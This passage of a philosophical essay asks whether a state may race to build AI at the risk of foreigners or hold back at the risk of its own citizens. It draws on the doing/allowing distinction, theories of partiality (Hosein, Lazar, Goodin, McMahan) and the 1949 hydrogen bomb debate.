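A medicines regulator that requires trials before a drug goes on sale delays good drugs as well as bad ones, and some patients die while they wait. Critics often say that regulators are too slow, and sometimes they are right, but few people would say that a careful regulator kills those patients. The regulator can answer that its rule protects the same public that has to wait. A government that slows AI to protect its own citizens from accidents can give the same defence, but the defence is weaker for a government that acts only for the sake of foreigners.

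Even if delay only allows deaths, it may allow too many to ignore. Suppose restraint in the invented example also delayed the cure by a year, adding 100,000 deaths. Restraint would then count as 105,000 deaths, and *w* would have to exceed 105 for restraint to be better. If the chance of that delay were only 1 in 20, restraint would count as 10,000 deaths and *w* would have to exceed 10. This is a more serious difficulty for restraint than the charge of murder, because it arises even for people who accept every distinction philosophers have drawn.

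The chance that patients die because a state holds back may be small. The fastest route to a lead over a rival may not be the fastest route to a cure. If the rival finds the cure first, patients elsewhere may get it soon afterwards. A serious accident could also set medicine back by more than a year. Nobody has reliable numbers for any of these possibilities, so anyone who claims that delay would cause deaths has to show how many, and why a slower programme could not prevent them.

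### Whether racing or holding back is normal

In the opening example, neither the sleeping government nor anyone else in the country did anything. If the American government fell asleep, AI companies would probably go on building. A government that stops them changes what would otherwise have happened, so by Donagan's test it does the harm that follows rather than merely allowing it.

Bennett's counterexample to Donagan's test fits this situation well. A spasm is about to jerk Henry's hand onto a button that would set off an alarm, and with great effort he holds his hand still. On Donagan's test, Henry makes the alarm stay silent, because it would have gone off if he had lost control. It is more natural to say that he didn't set it off. If a government has been funding and directing the race, we can think of its country's AI industry as its own hand, and in holding the industry back it does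 no more than Henry did. If the government has stayed out of the race, the companies are better seen as separate agents, and holding them back is like gripping somebody else's arm.

People's choices can depend on which outcome seems normal. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two plans against a disease expected to kill 600. The first plan would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Of those who saw this version, 72% chose the first plan. Another group was offered the same plans but told that 400 people would die for certain under the first, while the second had a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first plan.

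Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size, and that wording changes which of the two they see. Descriptions of AI policy can have the same effect. In the invented example, one can say that holding back loses 5,000 lives or that racing saves 5,000. Giving up the American lead looks like a loss to someone who takes it for granted, but it may look like a missed gain to someone who thinks the country has only recently won it.

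Some philosophers suspect that intuitions about doing and allowing harm only track the difference between losing something and failing to gain it. If so, running over the man in Driver would seem wrong only because he loses his life while the five merely fail to be saved. Kamm answers with a case in which everyone stands to lose their life. Poisonous snakes will reach a town in a few hours and kill everyone who is unprotected. You are driving five healthy people to hospital for an antivenom, and you will be late unless you run over one healthy person who is blocking the road. The five would now be losing their lives too, yet it still seems wrong to run over the one.

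Kamm also thinks that wording can't change the correct baseline. Unless a harm has more than one sufficient cause, she takes the baseline to be what would happen if the agent did not intervene. Colombo replies that her claim about wording depends on already accepting a particular account of doing and allowing. Her view also leaves the question about Henry open, because we still have to decide whether a government that restrains its industry is intervening. Colombo nevertheless thinks intuitions about doing and allowing are generally trustworthy, although he has more recently suggested that they are less reliable in unusual or underdescribed cases. A race between states to build AI is unusual, and most descriptions of it are incomplete.

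### How people judge removed barriers

Cushman and colleagues found that people who disapprove of some conduct are more likely to describe it as doing harm rather than allowing it. They don't think this is a special problem for the distinction, since moral views also influence what people say about causes and intentions. In AI policy, disapproval can distort judgments of restraint as well as of racing. Someone who already thinks slowing down is reckless may say that restraint does harm to citizens, and then use that description as an argument against restraint.

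Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, tested how people classify removed barriers. They ran three online experiments, each with 240 participants in the United States. Each participant read one story about John, Tom and a cart that rolls down a hill and injures Tom. In one story John pushes the cart. In another he could put a rock in its way but doesn't. In a third he removes a rock that would have stopped it, and in a fourth he puts down a rock that keeps Tom from getting out of the way. Each story had two versions. In one, John knew that Tom would be hurt and could have avoided it without giving anything up. In the other, he didn't know and couldn't have been expected to. Thirty people read each version.

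The first group had to say whether John did harm or allowed it. A second group could also choose "enabling harm". The third group rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the version in which John knew.

| What John does | Comparable state policy | "Doing harm", two options | "Enabling harm", three options | Should compensate |
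|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | Releasing a harmful system | 83%, 57% | 13%, 53% | 6.17, 4.87 |
| Leaves the cart alone | Never building a defence | 10%, 7% | 20%, 17% | 4.27, 2.63 |
| Removes the rock | Dismantling a defence | 63%, 20% | 37%, 63% | 5.87, 2.50 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | Forbidding companies to build one | 60%, 40% | 53%, 77% | 6.00, 2.60 |

People given only two options treated removing the rock and blocking the escape as somewhere between pushing the cart and leaving it alone. When "enabling" was also an option, it was the most common answer for both. Barry and colleagues conclude that philosophers should work with three categories.

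The results are less tidy than this suggests. When John didn't know that Tom was there, 53% said that he enabled the harm by pushing the cart, although philosophers treat pushing as a clear case of doing. Some participants may have used "enabling" as a milder word for someone they didn't blame. John's knowledge also mattered when he removed the rock. Among participants given two possible answers, 63% said that he did harm if he knew about Tom, but only 20% if he didn't. When he knew and participants had three possible answers, they split almost evenly, with 11 of the 30 choosing enabling, ten doing and nine allowing.

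That version is closest to a government that dismantles a defence while aware of the rival, but the comparison is imperfect. John could have left the rock where it was with no bad consequences, whereas a government that holds back believes that keeping its systems would endanger people abroad. The stories also have no third person who chooses to push the cart, as a rival's leaders would choose to attack. And a government has a duty to look after its citizens, which John does not have toward Tom.

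The answers about compensation may be more useful to a government than the labels. When John knew the danger, people thought he owed Tom nearly as much for removing the rock as for pushing the cart, and clearly more than for leaving the cart alone. A government that plans to give up a working defence also knows the danger, so it could set money aside for people who would suffer in an attack, and pay for other protection before it switches anything off.

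## Which duty comes first, and can duties to compatriots change the order?

A state that races may do harm to foreigners or only allow it, and a state that holds back may do harm to compatriots or only allow it. The priority of negative duties protects foreigners when only racing does harm, and compatriots when only holding back does harm. It gives no guidance when both do harm or both only allow it.

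### Four combinations

A state can either do harm or allow it, whether it races or holds back. If a system escapes from a state laboratory and kills people abroad, the state does harm. If thieves kill people with a stolen model, Hosein would say that the state only allows harm. A state that never builds a defence allows a rival's attack, but one that makes a company delete a model that is protecting hospitals does harm, by McMahan's test.

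If racing would do harm and restraint would only allow it, foreigners are in the position of the man lying in the road in Driver, and the priority protects them. If restraint would do harm and racing would only allow it, the priority protects compatriots instead. If both policies would do harm, the state is like the tram driver, who kills somebody whichever way he steers. If both would only allow harm, it is like a lifeguard who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers. In these last two cases the priority doesn't apply, so the state has to decide by the number of deaths and by how much partiality it may show, meaning how much extra weight it may give its own people because of its relationship with them.

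In the invented example, racing leads to 1,000 expected deaths abroad and restraint to 5,000 at home. Suppose that one death the state brings about counts as much as 20 deaths it allows, and that one compatriot's death counts as much as two foreigners' deaths.

| Danger of racing | Way of holding back | Whom the priority protects | Racing weighs | Restraint weighs | The state should |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
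| A system escapes from a state laboratory (doing) | Never building a defence (allowing) | Foreigners | 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 | 5,000 × 2 = 10,000 | Hold back |
| A system escapes from a state laboratory (doing) | Deleting a company's working defence (doing) | Nobody | 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 | 5,000 × 2 × 20 = 200,000 | Race |
| Thieves use a stolen model (allowing) | Never building a defence (allowing) | Nobody | 1,000 | 5,000 × 2 = 10,000 | Race |
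| Thieves use a stolen model (allowing) | Deleting a company's working defence (doing) | Compatriots | 1,000 | 5,000 × 2 × 20 = 200,000 | Race |

Where both policies do harm, the factor of 20 cancels out, leaving 1,000 against 10,000, the same as where both only allow it. In either case racing would be the better choice even if compatriots counted no more than foreigners, because it leads to fewer deaths. Partiality changes the choice only when racing would lead to more deaths abroad than holding back would at home. If racing led to 8,000 deaths abroad, an impartial state would hold back, but a state that counted compatriots twice would race, because the 5,000 deaths at home would count as 10,000.

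Holding back is the better choice only when racing counts as doing harm and holding back does not. Even then, racing is better once a compatriot counts for more than four foreigners, because 5,000 deaths at home times four equals the weighted total of 20,000 for deaths abroad. In general, with five deaths at home for every one abroad, the weight for doing harm has to be more than five times the weight for compatriots to justify holding back. On these figures, someone who would refuse to run over the man in the road to save eight people, but would do it to save nine, should hold back if all lives count alike and race if compatriots count double.

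### The trouble with multiplying

Many deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, would accept the table's account of whom the priority protects but reject its sums. On Quinn's view, the man in the road has a say over what happens to his body. Giving his death a weight of 20 lets anyone override his refusal by finding enough people to save.

Multiplication also gives bad results in families. Most people think a father may rescue his own child from a fire before he rescues five strangers, so suppose each of his children weighs as much as six strangers. In Lee's example, a father could save his five dying children by killing a stranger for his organs. The children's lives weigh 30 and the stranger's death weighs 20, so he should kill the stranger, which hardly anybody would accept. One could reply that killing someone for his organs deserves a much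 higher weight than 20. But then no single weight fits every way of doing harm, and somebody has to decide which weight suits an AI accident.

McMahan, in *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"*, raises two doubts about comparisons of this kind. First, following Kamm, he suggests that some considerations may arise only when one of the options is a killing. If so, we can learn little about whom a father may kill from the weight he gives his child when choosing whom to save from a fire. Second, killings and failures to save may be only roughly comparable. If they are, there is no exact rate of exchange between them, so nobody could find one even with perfect information.

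The sums are still useful. Hosein accepts that large enough benefits can justify harming someone, and anyone who accepts this needs some idea of how large the benefits must be. The sums also show that when only racing does harm, giving enough extra weight to compatriots can still change the verdict from restraint to racing.

### Whether a duty to protect can permit harm

When only racing does harm, counting compatriots twice doesn't change the verdict on the original figures, because 20,000 is more than both 10,000 and 5,000. If restraint instead led to 12,000 expected deaths at home, the doubling would reverse the verdict. Racing would be worse without it, by 20,000 to 12,000, but restraint would be worse with it, by 24,000 to 20,000.

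In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, Hosein first considers people to whom the state owes the same special duty. A duty to protect someone is a reason both to help him and not to harm him. A bodyguard fails her employer if she lets someone punch him or if she punches him herself. Police officers likewise have to take special care that their own stray bullets don't hit the citizens they protect. Hosein concludes that special duties strengthen both the reasons to aid and the reasons not to harm, and leave the balance between them unchanged.

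This matters for racing because an accident could kill compatriots too. Suppose that in the example racing would also kill an expected 250 of them. The state would cause these deaths, so each counts 20 times, and this doubles to 40 because the victims are compatriots. That adds 10,000 to the weight of the deaths from racing, for a total of 30,000, compared with 10,000 for restraint. Giving compatriots more weight no longer helps the case for racing, because it adds the same amount to both sides (250 deaths counted 20 times equal 5,000 counted once). The state should therefore hold back however much it favours its own people.

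Hosein also uses a case from the legal philosopher Michael Moore. Several decades ago, a father killed his eight-year-old son with poisoned Halloween candy to collect on a life insurance policy. Moore imagines that the boy's mother had no part in the poisoning but had an antidote, and withheld it to collect on a policy of her own. He thinks both parents should be guilty of murder but that the father is more to blame. Hosein agrees and infers that doing harm is worse than allowing it, even when the agent has a special duty to the victim.

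People who saw no difference between Smith, who drowned his cousin, and Jones, who watched his cousin drown, will probably see none between these parents. Quinn's reply to Rachels also applies here, because the case concerns blame and not what it takes to justify an act. A bigger problem is that the case has only one victim, and both parents owe him the same duty. The case supports Hosein's claim about citizens, but it differs from racing, where a state has a special duty to the people it protects and no such duty to most of the people it endangers.

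Hosein recognises that foreigners need a separate argument. He warns that if harming a foreigner were no worse than failing to protect a citizen, a government could much more easily justify killing and torturing foreigners in a war on terror. In his first example, you accept tickets to a show in return for promising to stab a third person with your pen. You still may not stab her, and you should give the tickets back. Hosein thinks the promise gives you no extra reason to stab her, not even one that her right outweighs.

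Hosein argues that people can give away only what is theirs. If you trade your iPod for tickets, the seller gains a right to it because you owned it. She would gain no right to an iPod that belonged to somebody else. Likewise, a bodyguard can promise to wade into a pond or take a punch for a client, because she has rights over her own body, but she can't promise to break a bystander's leg. Hosein concludes that people and states can acquire special duties only within the limits set by other people's rights not to be harmed. On this view, a government can commit its own budget and its volunteers to defending its citizens, but it can't commit the safety of a farmer in Peru.

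The argument works well for duties that come from promises. But parents' duty to protect their children doesn't come from an exchange, and many people think citizenship resembles family in this respect. Hosein can still appeal to the ordinary judgment that adopting a child doesn't entitle anyone to hurt other children for its benefit.

His principle also has an awkward consequence when both policies do harm. Suppose that racing would kill 8,000 foreigners, while holding back by deleting the company's model would kill 5,000 compatriots. Apart from any special duty, the state should hold back because that would kill fewer people. Under his principle, a special duty can never make it right to harm people whom it would otherwise be wrong to harm, so the state should still hold back, and partiality could only break ties. But Hosein also thinks that a duty to protect people adds to the reasons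 against harming them, which would favour racing here.

Hosein's second defence is that even if special duties did supply reasons to harm outsiders, it would be a surprising coincidence if they made failing a citizen exactly as bad as harming a foreigner. He argues that citizens' giving up so much of their freedom to the state would not make its duties to them that strong. If a client paid you millions to guard her life, or had once saved yours, you still could not kill an innocent person to save her. Shared nationality would not make the duties strong enough either, since national ties are surely no closer than family ties, and we don't think people may kill outsiders to save a relative. Similarly, police who have promised to protect a witness may not kill a bystander to keep the promise.

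These judgments concern killing one person to save another, but in the invented example, racing saves five compatriots for every foreigner it kills. Someone could agree with Hosein about the witness and the bystander and still think that special ties lower the number of lives that must be saved to justify a killing, perhaps from 20 to 10. Only his principle about the limits of special duties rules that out, so much of his case against partiality depends on that principle.

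The philosopher Thomas Pogge ranks negative duties (not to harm) toward foreigners above positive duties (to aid) toward compatriots. Lazar, in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, lists him among the many philosophers who think that duties to associates, such as family, friends and others with whom we share a morally important relationship, can't override serious negative duties owed to everyone. Lazar calls this view the orthodoxy and rejects it. He argues that harming and failing to aid differ in degree and not in kind, because otherwise we would have to let someone die rather than do even a trivial harm.

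Defenders of the ranking can answer that they mean only serious harms, such as death. But a racing state mostly imposes small risks of death on foreigners, so defenders would have to say how large a risk counts as serious. If even the smallest risk counted, the state could never test a new vaccine that might spread across a border.

### Helping compatriots more and harming them more

The moral case for racing that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe assumes a cosmopolitan morality, which counts everyone equally. A government could instead appeal to partiality and argue that it races for its own people's sake and that morality allows this, without claiming that its victory would be good for the world.

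Nearly everyone accepts some partiality in choosing whom to rescue. The philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire in which you can save either a great public benefactor or your own mother. He would have saved the benefactor, asking "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'" that could justify doing otherwise, but few readers have agreed. A state faces a similar choice when racing and restraint would both allow harm rather than do it. Readers' disagreement with Godwin supports giving compatriots extra weight in that case, if they are at all like relatives.

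The political philosopher David Miller argues that people may owe more to their compatriots than to strangers simply because they are compatriots, and that most of us already act as if this were true. Britons, for example, readily set up a welfare scheme even though only people in Britain will benefit from it. But a welfare scheme helps citizens without harming anyone abroad. People can owe their compatriots more help and still owe foreigners just as much protection from harm.

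Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, also replies to Miller. He grants that if people have national feelings, institutions should respect them, but he finds that Miller gives no reason why people should have such feelings, or why they shouldn't extend them to the whole world. A defender of Miller could answer that parents needn't prove they should love their children before we ask what they owe them. This seems fair, though it makes the duty depend on a feeling that many citizens may not have for millions of compatriots they have never met.

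Goodin's own evidence comes from law, which he treats as a rough guide to settled moral opinion. It shows that states must treat foreigners better than citizens in some ways:

- A government that needs ships for a war may requisition a British ship in Dutch waters if it is the British government, but not a Dutch ship in British waters, except in an extreme emergency.
- It may generally conscript its citizens even if they live abroad, but not foreigners who live in the country.
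- It may dam a river at the expense of citizens downstream, but not if the river flows on into another country and the people downstream are foreigners.
- It may let a factory's fumes damage its citizens' health and property, but not if the fumes cross the border.

States may also treat foreigners worse than citizens. They must protect citizens from attack, even abroad, and provide them with basic necessities, but without a treaty they owe neither to foreigners in other countries. They may bar foreign residents from voting and from some jobs. In Goodin's summary, among compatriots "positive duties wax while negative ones wane".

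This pattern is a reason not to count compatriots twice in every combination. It supports giving them extra weight when the state is deciding whom to help, but it suggests giving foreigners extra weight when the state is deciding whom to harm. In the example, extra weight for foreigners wouldn't change the verdict where both policies do harm unless one foreigner counted for more than five compatriots, though it would matter if the numbers were closer. Where only racing does harm, it further supports the foreigners' side.

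Goodin's examples mostly concern money, property, water and air, and they do not imply that a government may kill its citizens more readily than foreigners. His closest example to an AI accident is nuclear. American law capped what the operators of a civilian reactor would have to pay after an accident, at $560 million by Goodin's account. If a reactor in Detroit had melted down and contaminated Canada, he says, international law would not have recognised that cap for damage to Canadians. By the same reasoning, a government that capped the liability of its AI companies to speed them up could ask its own citizens to accept the cap, but not the people of other countries.

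The pattern is hard to explain if special relationships simply strengthen every duty, because harming compatriots would then be harder to justify, not easier. Goodin considers whether a country might be a club for mutual benefit, whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. That would explain why a state may tax and conscript its members but must leave outsiders alone. But such a club would admit every foreign worker who contributes more than he takes, and exclude people born with disabilities so severe that they can never contribute. Countries often do neither, and most people are glad that they don't exclude disabled people.

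Goodin prefers to think of special duties as general duties that people have divided up. If a hundred swimmers all rushed to save one drowning man, several might drown, so a beach appoints a lifeguard. A hospital likewise assigns each patient to a doctor instead of having every doctor spend a few minutes with every patient. Goodin thinks borders similarly give each state responsibility for some of the people to whom everyone has duties.

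If that is right, a state's duty to its citizens comes entirely from duties to people in general, and those wider duties can sometimes override it. A doctor can't justify taking a kidney from a colleague's patient by saying that she is responsible only for her own patients. The system also depends on everyone having a competent protector. Goodin holds that people whose protector can't protect them become the responsibility of all states together, and that a state would be wrong to press its own citizens' claims strongly at their expense. A nurse in Kenya has a government, but it can do little about an accident in an American or Chinese AI laboratory, so she may be as unprotected from that danger as a stateless refugee.

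The theory's weak point is that it treats a state's duty to its citizens as an administrative convenience. Most people would say that a mother should care for her child because it is hers, even if a well-run orphanage would do it better. But a state is not a parent to its citizens, and Goodin's account describes a defence ministry's duties better than a family's.

### A meteor, a daughter and a bystander

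Lazar gives the most detailed argument that a special duty can outweigh the duty not to kill. It begins with a meteor falling towards five people, which a woman with a missile launcher can divert, but it will then kill one bystander. Lazar thinks she ought to divert it. In a second case, two meteors are falling, one towards five strangers and one towards her daughter, and she has only one missile. The meteor she diverts will land in an empty field. Lazar thinks she ought to save her daughter.

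If the mother has stronger reasons to save her daughter than to save the five, and stronger reasons to save the five than to avoid killing the bystander, then she has stronger reasons to save her daughter than to avoid killing the bystander. So if a single meteor were falling towards the daughter, the mother ought to divert it even if it would then kill the bystander. Lazar illustrates this ordering with invented numbers, giving the mother's reasons against killing the bystander a weight of 1,000, her reasons for saving the five 1,050, and her reasons for saving her daughter 1,100. He calculates each total from the victims' interests and how she would be treating them, so he doesn't need a single multiplier.

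Some readers will think that the mother may save her daughter before the five only because morality can't demand so great a sacrifice from her. Lazar admits that this reason doesn't extend to killing. A woman may save her own life rather than the lives of ten strangers, but it isn't plausible that she may kill two people to save herself. His argument works best if the mother has a duty to save her daughter. A government would make no such personal sacrifice, so it could appeal only to its duty to its citizens.

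Lazar limits the conclusion to cases in which the killer saves at least as many people as she kills, doesn't intend the death, and gains nothing from the victim's presence. So he denies that a mother may kill a stranger for his organs, since she would be using him. A racing state appears to meet these conditions. It doesn't aim at deaths abroad, it would do just as well if the people there didn't exist, and in the example it saves five people for every one it kills. The ratio is the same in Lazar's first case, where the mother may kill the bystander even though the five are strangers to her. At first sight, then, racing would be permissible even without an appeal to partiality.

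McMahan explains why this conclusion doesn't follow. The mother moves an existing threat. Foot compared her tram with a hospital in which doctors can save five patients only by releasing a gas that will kill a sixth. Most people think the doctors may not release it, although the numbers are the same. The doctors would be creating a new threat. Likewise, McMahan thinks the mother should not set off a bomb that would kill a bystander, even if that were the only way to save her daughter from the meteor. A racing state is much more like the doctors, because it protects its citizens by creating systems that may kill people whom the rival was not threatening.

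Lazar, in *A Reply to McMahan*, answers that killings can be more or less wrongful in many ways, and that special duties can justify the less wrongful ones. How wrongful a killing is depends partly on whether the killer intends the death, uses the victim or acts recklessly, and on whether the victim is vulnerable. In his original article he also says that killing is less wrongful if the victim chose to face the danger, as many soldiers do. McMahan doubts that vulnerability matters in this way, because it would then be worse to kill soldiers with long-range artillery than at close quarters.

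Racing does fairly well by two of Lazar's standards, since it doesn't involve killing on purpose or using anybody. It does badly by the others, because a nurse in Kenya, for example, has not chosen the danger and can't defend herself, and a state that gives up safety for speed is at least close to reckless. Even if Lazar is right that special duties can justify some killings, deaths caused by racing don't look like one of the easier cases to justify.

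### From a family to a country

Lazar argues from duties between parents and children, friends, lovers and comrades in arms, and doesn't claim that citizenship itself creates duties strong enough to kill for. To explain how an army can act on these personal duties, he imagines a village of a hundred families attacked by raiders, each with an innocent person tied to his horse as a shield. The villagers defend their families although they might hit some of the innocent people. Later they appoint their best fighters as guards. Lazar thinks that if each villager had a good enough reason to fight for her own family, the guards may act on those reasons when the raiders return. On this account, a defence ministry that builds AI could also be acting for millions of parents, even if people owe nothing special to compatriots as such.

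McMahan replies that such reasons are plausible only for the closest relationships, and that a mother may not kill a bystander to save a neighbour. A soldier also hardly ever knows that killing someone will save his own child, and at most it may slightly reduce a risk to her. In a country of 300 million people, 5,000 expected deaths from restraint would give each child about a 1 in 60,000 chance of dying. Killing a bystander to spare a child a risk of that size is harder to justify than killing him to save her from certain death. But racing also imposes only a small risk on each person abroad, so a racing state is not quite like a soldier who kills a particular man. Lazar can add that the guards act for the whole village, which has many children.

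Two limits that Lazar sets on his own argument make racing harder still to justify. First, the argument covers threats to people's lives and other vital interests, not threats to territory or political institutions. Many supporters of racing fear that an authoritarian state will dominate their country and abolish free elections. That would be a terrible loss, but on Lazar's account preventing it would not justify killing innocent people unless the domination also threatened the lives of people whom citizens love. Second, Lazar says that people often protect their families best by stopping a war before it starts, and that fighting becomes a duty when they can do nothing to prevent it, perhaps because their own leaders are set on it. Soldiers and parents may be in that position, but leaders have less claim to be. A cabinet that has not seriously tried to negotiate can't defend racing as the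 only way left to protect the nation's children.

The rival state can make the same argument. Lazar accepts that soldiers on both sides of a war can sometimes fight justifiably, since both sides have families to protect. If American officials may endanger people abroad for the sake of American children, Chinese officials may do the same for theirs. Families in Peru and Kenya would then face both dangers, and neither government would be acting for them.

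McMahan thinks that in rare circumstances consequences override constraints that would otherwise be decisive, so very large stakes may override any ordering of these duties. A state might be justified in racing to prevent a rival from killing hundreds of millions of people, but it would have to hold back if its own racing were more likely than the rival to cause a catastrophe on that scale.

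## How was the same question argued over the hydrogen bomb and nuclear disarmament?

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, about three years sooner than American intelligence had expected. The United States then had to decide whether to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", in which an atomic bomb sets off a much larger explosion in heavy forms of hydrogen. Officials and scientists debated this for a few months, largely in secret. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), the debate raised the questions of whether the country could in good conscience build a bomb likely to kill civilians and whether, given what Americans believed about Stalin, it could in good conscience not build one.

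The New York Review of Books dates the first recorded recommendation to go ahead to 5 October, when Lewis Strauss called for "an intensive effort to get ahead". Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the nuclear weapons programme.

### The scientists' advice

The commission put the question to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee met on 29 and 30 October, and none of the eight members present supported a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. A single bomb might devastate hundreds of square miles, so it could not be used only against military targets.

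In the same report, the advisers urged the commission to study ways of producing more explosive material for atomic bombs and to put more effort into atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they were not proposing to disarm.

In 1949, six members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, signed a majority annex recommending that the United States never build the hydrogen bomb. Their main reason was a judgment about consequences, that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who wrote a separate annex, came closer to saying that building it was wrong in itself. They called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to declare it "wrong on fundamental ethical principles" even to start a programme. They wrote that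 no ethics that gives people dignity, including people in an enemy country, could justify using it.

Fermi and Rabi's annex used stronger moral language than the other, but its position was more conditional. They wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge, and their own commitment depended on how the Soviet government responded. According to Galison and Bernstein, Fermi reluctantly concluded that America would have to build the bomb if the Soviets did, whereas Oppenheimer and Conant opposed building it even then.

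Both groups considered what would happen if the Soviet Union got the hydrogen bomb first. The majority argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building the weapon, and that if they used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its many atomic bombs as with a hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi also relied on the atomic stockpile, and thought that the United States could probably detect a Soviet test. If both groups were right, holding back would leave Americans no less safe, and the state would not have to choose between sparing foreigners and protecting compatriots.

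The commission itself split three to two. Its chairman, Lilienthal (1949), sent President Truman a memorandum, now printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, in which he and two colleagues advised against building the bomb "at this time". One of those colleagues, Henry Smyth, observed that a decision not to build is easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

### The case for building

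Gordon Dean, who voted with Strauss, objected in the same memorandum that renouncing the bomb would "grant to the USSR a potential monopoly". He wanted to try secret arms control talks first and build the bomb if they failed. His word "grant" suggests that the United States would be giving the Soviets a monopoly by holding back, although they would have had to build the bomb themselves.

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote Truman the fullest argument for building the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. He accused its opponents of inconsistency. He asked why they objected to the Super in particular if it could do no more than existing weapons, and argued that if it could do far more, atomic bombs would be a poor response to it. By his figures, it would take about 143 atomic bombs to match one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. He saw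 no moral line between one large explosion and many smaller ones, and pointed out that the wartime air raids on Hamburg had killed more people than the Hiroshima bomb. He thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the Super first, but saw "a chance of saving ourselves" if America did.

In *The United States Military Position* (1949), the Joint Chiefs of Staff called sole Soviet possession of the hydrogen bomb "intolerable" and held that military considerations decisively outweighed any moral objections. They also argued that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building the bomb. Strauss, in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), likewise argued that American restraint would not stop the Soviets, and he doubted that the Kremlin would believe an American renunciation. He added that a later reversal might look like a declaration of hostile intent.

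Supporters of the hydrogen bomb treated not building it as a failure to protect Americans, while opponents treated building it as a wrong to humanity, or at least a great danger to it. But neither side asked how many Americans would have to be left unprotected to justify endangering one foreigner. They disagreed mostly about facts, as people often do about AI. The opponents denied that restraint would leave Americans unprotected, and the supporters thought building the bomb might prevent a war.

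On 31 January 1950, Truman decided that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he gave as his reason that it was "part of my responsibility as Commander in Chief" to ensure that the country could defend itself. His order to the commission, in a letter to Lilienthal the same day (Truman, 1950), sounds more modest: it was to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes the document that recommended the accompanying policy review, which raised the question of whether even a feasibility programme "prejudges the more fundamental decisions". The programme probably did prejudge them, since the advisers had already explained that only a test could settle whether the bomb worked.

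### What the Soviet Union was doing

The Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb when Truman decided to pursue one. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), describes theoretical work from 1946 and a second group, formed in 1948, that included the physicist Andrei Sakharov. By the end of 1948 Sakharov had proposed the layered design that the Soviets tested in August 1953. That bomb was much weaker than the device the United States had tested in November 1952. In November 1955 the Soviets tested a more powerful two-stage bomb, which Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* counts as their first true hydrogen bomb.

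Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have gone ahead whatever the Americans did, and would have taken an American renunciation for a trick or a sign of weakness. He was not in Stalin's inner circle, so this is informed opinion rather than proof, but it supports Strauss's prediction about the Kremlin. American policy may still have affected the pace. A Soviet government order to develop the weapon, published in the 1990s, is dated 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement.

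Even if the Soviets would have gone ahead anyway, the United States didn't necessarily have to race them. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the advisers had been basically right. He thought the United States could have waited for the Soviet test of 1953 before starting its own programme, because its atomic bombs were enough to deter an attack in the meantime. By late 1952 it had tested an atomic bomb of about 500 kilotons, more than thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. York's argument depends on how Soviet leaders would have behaved with a temporary lead, which nobody can check.

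Oppenheimer dropped his opposition after Edward Teller's work in 1951 showed that the bomb could be built. According to Milestone Documents, he did so largely because he thought the Soviets would inevitably build one. At the 1954 hearing that cost him his security clearance, he admitted that the majority annex had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort (Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*).

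### Finnis, Boyle and Grisez on giving up the deterrent

By the 1980s both superpowers had thousands of hydrogen bombs, and philosophers were asking whether the West could keep threatening to use them. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued that it could not, even if the Soviet Union then dominated the West:

1. It is always wrong to intend to kill innocent people.
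2. Western deterrence includes threats to destroy Soviet cities if the Soviets attack, and these threats work by promising to kill innocent people.
3. The threats are not a bluff.
4. Someone who intends to do something wrong if a certain condition is met already has a wrongful intention, even if the condition is never met.
5. So the West must give up its deterrent.

The third step is the easiest to doubt, because a president might privately have decided never to retaliate. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez reply that deterrence is something a whole nation does. A president who is bluffing still asks submarine crews to be ready to launch and voters to support the threat, and most of those crews and voters are not bluffing.

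They regard Soviet rule as a grave evil that governments have a serious duty to prevent, and they don't claim that disarmament would turn out well. But they hold that this duty covers only what a government may permissibly do, and that it is better to suffer evil than to do it. They also deny that anyone can calculate whether nuclear war or Soviet domination would be worse, because the two destroy different goods that have no common measure. Applied to the earlier sums, their view is that no number of compatriots saved could justify intentionally killing one innocent person.

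Their argument also applies to the 1949 committee. Fermi and Rabi rejected the Super while relying on atomic bombs for retaliation, and those bombs would have killed civilians too. On this view, McMahon was right that there is no moral difference between the large bomb and the small ones, but he should have concluded that both were forbidden.

### Kavka on threats and self-defence

The fourth step was already in dispute. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka imagines a case where only a sincere intention to retaliate will prevent a terrible attack, and the intention will very probably succeed. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would be wrong, because it would kill innocent people and save nobody. Kavka argues that it can still be right to form the intention. An intention usually matters only because it leads to the act, but this one does good of its own by making the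 act unnecessary.

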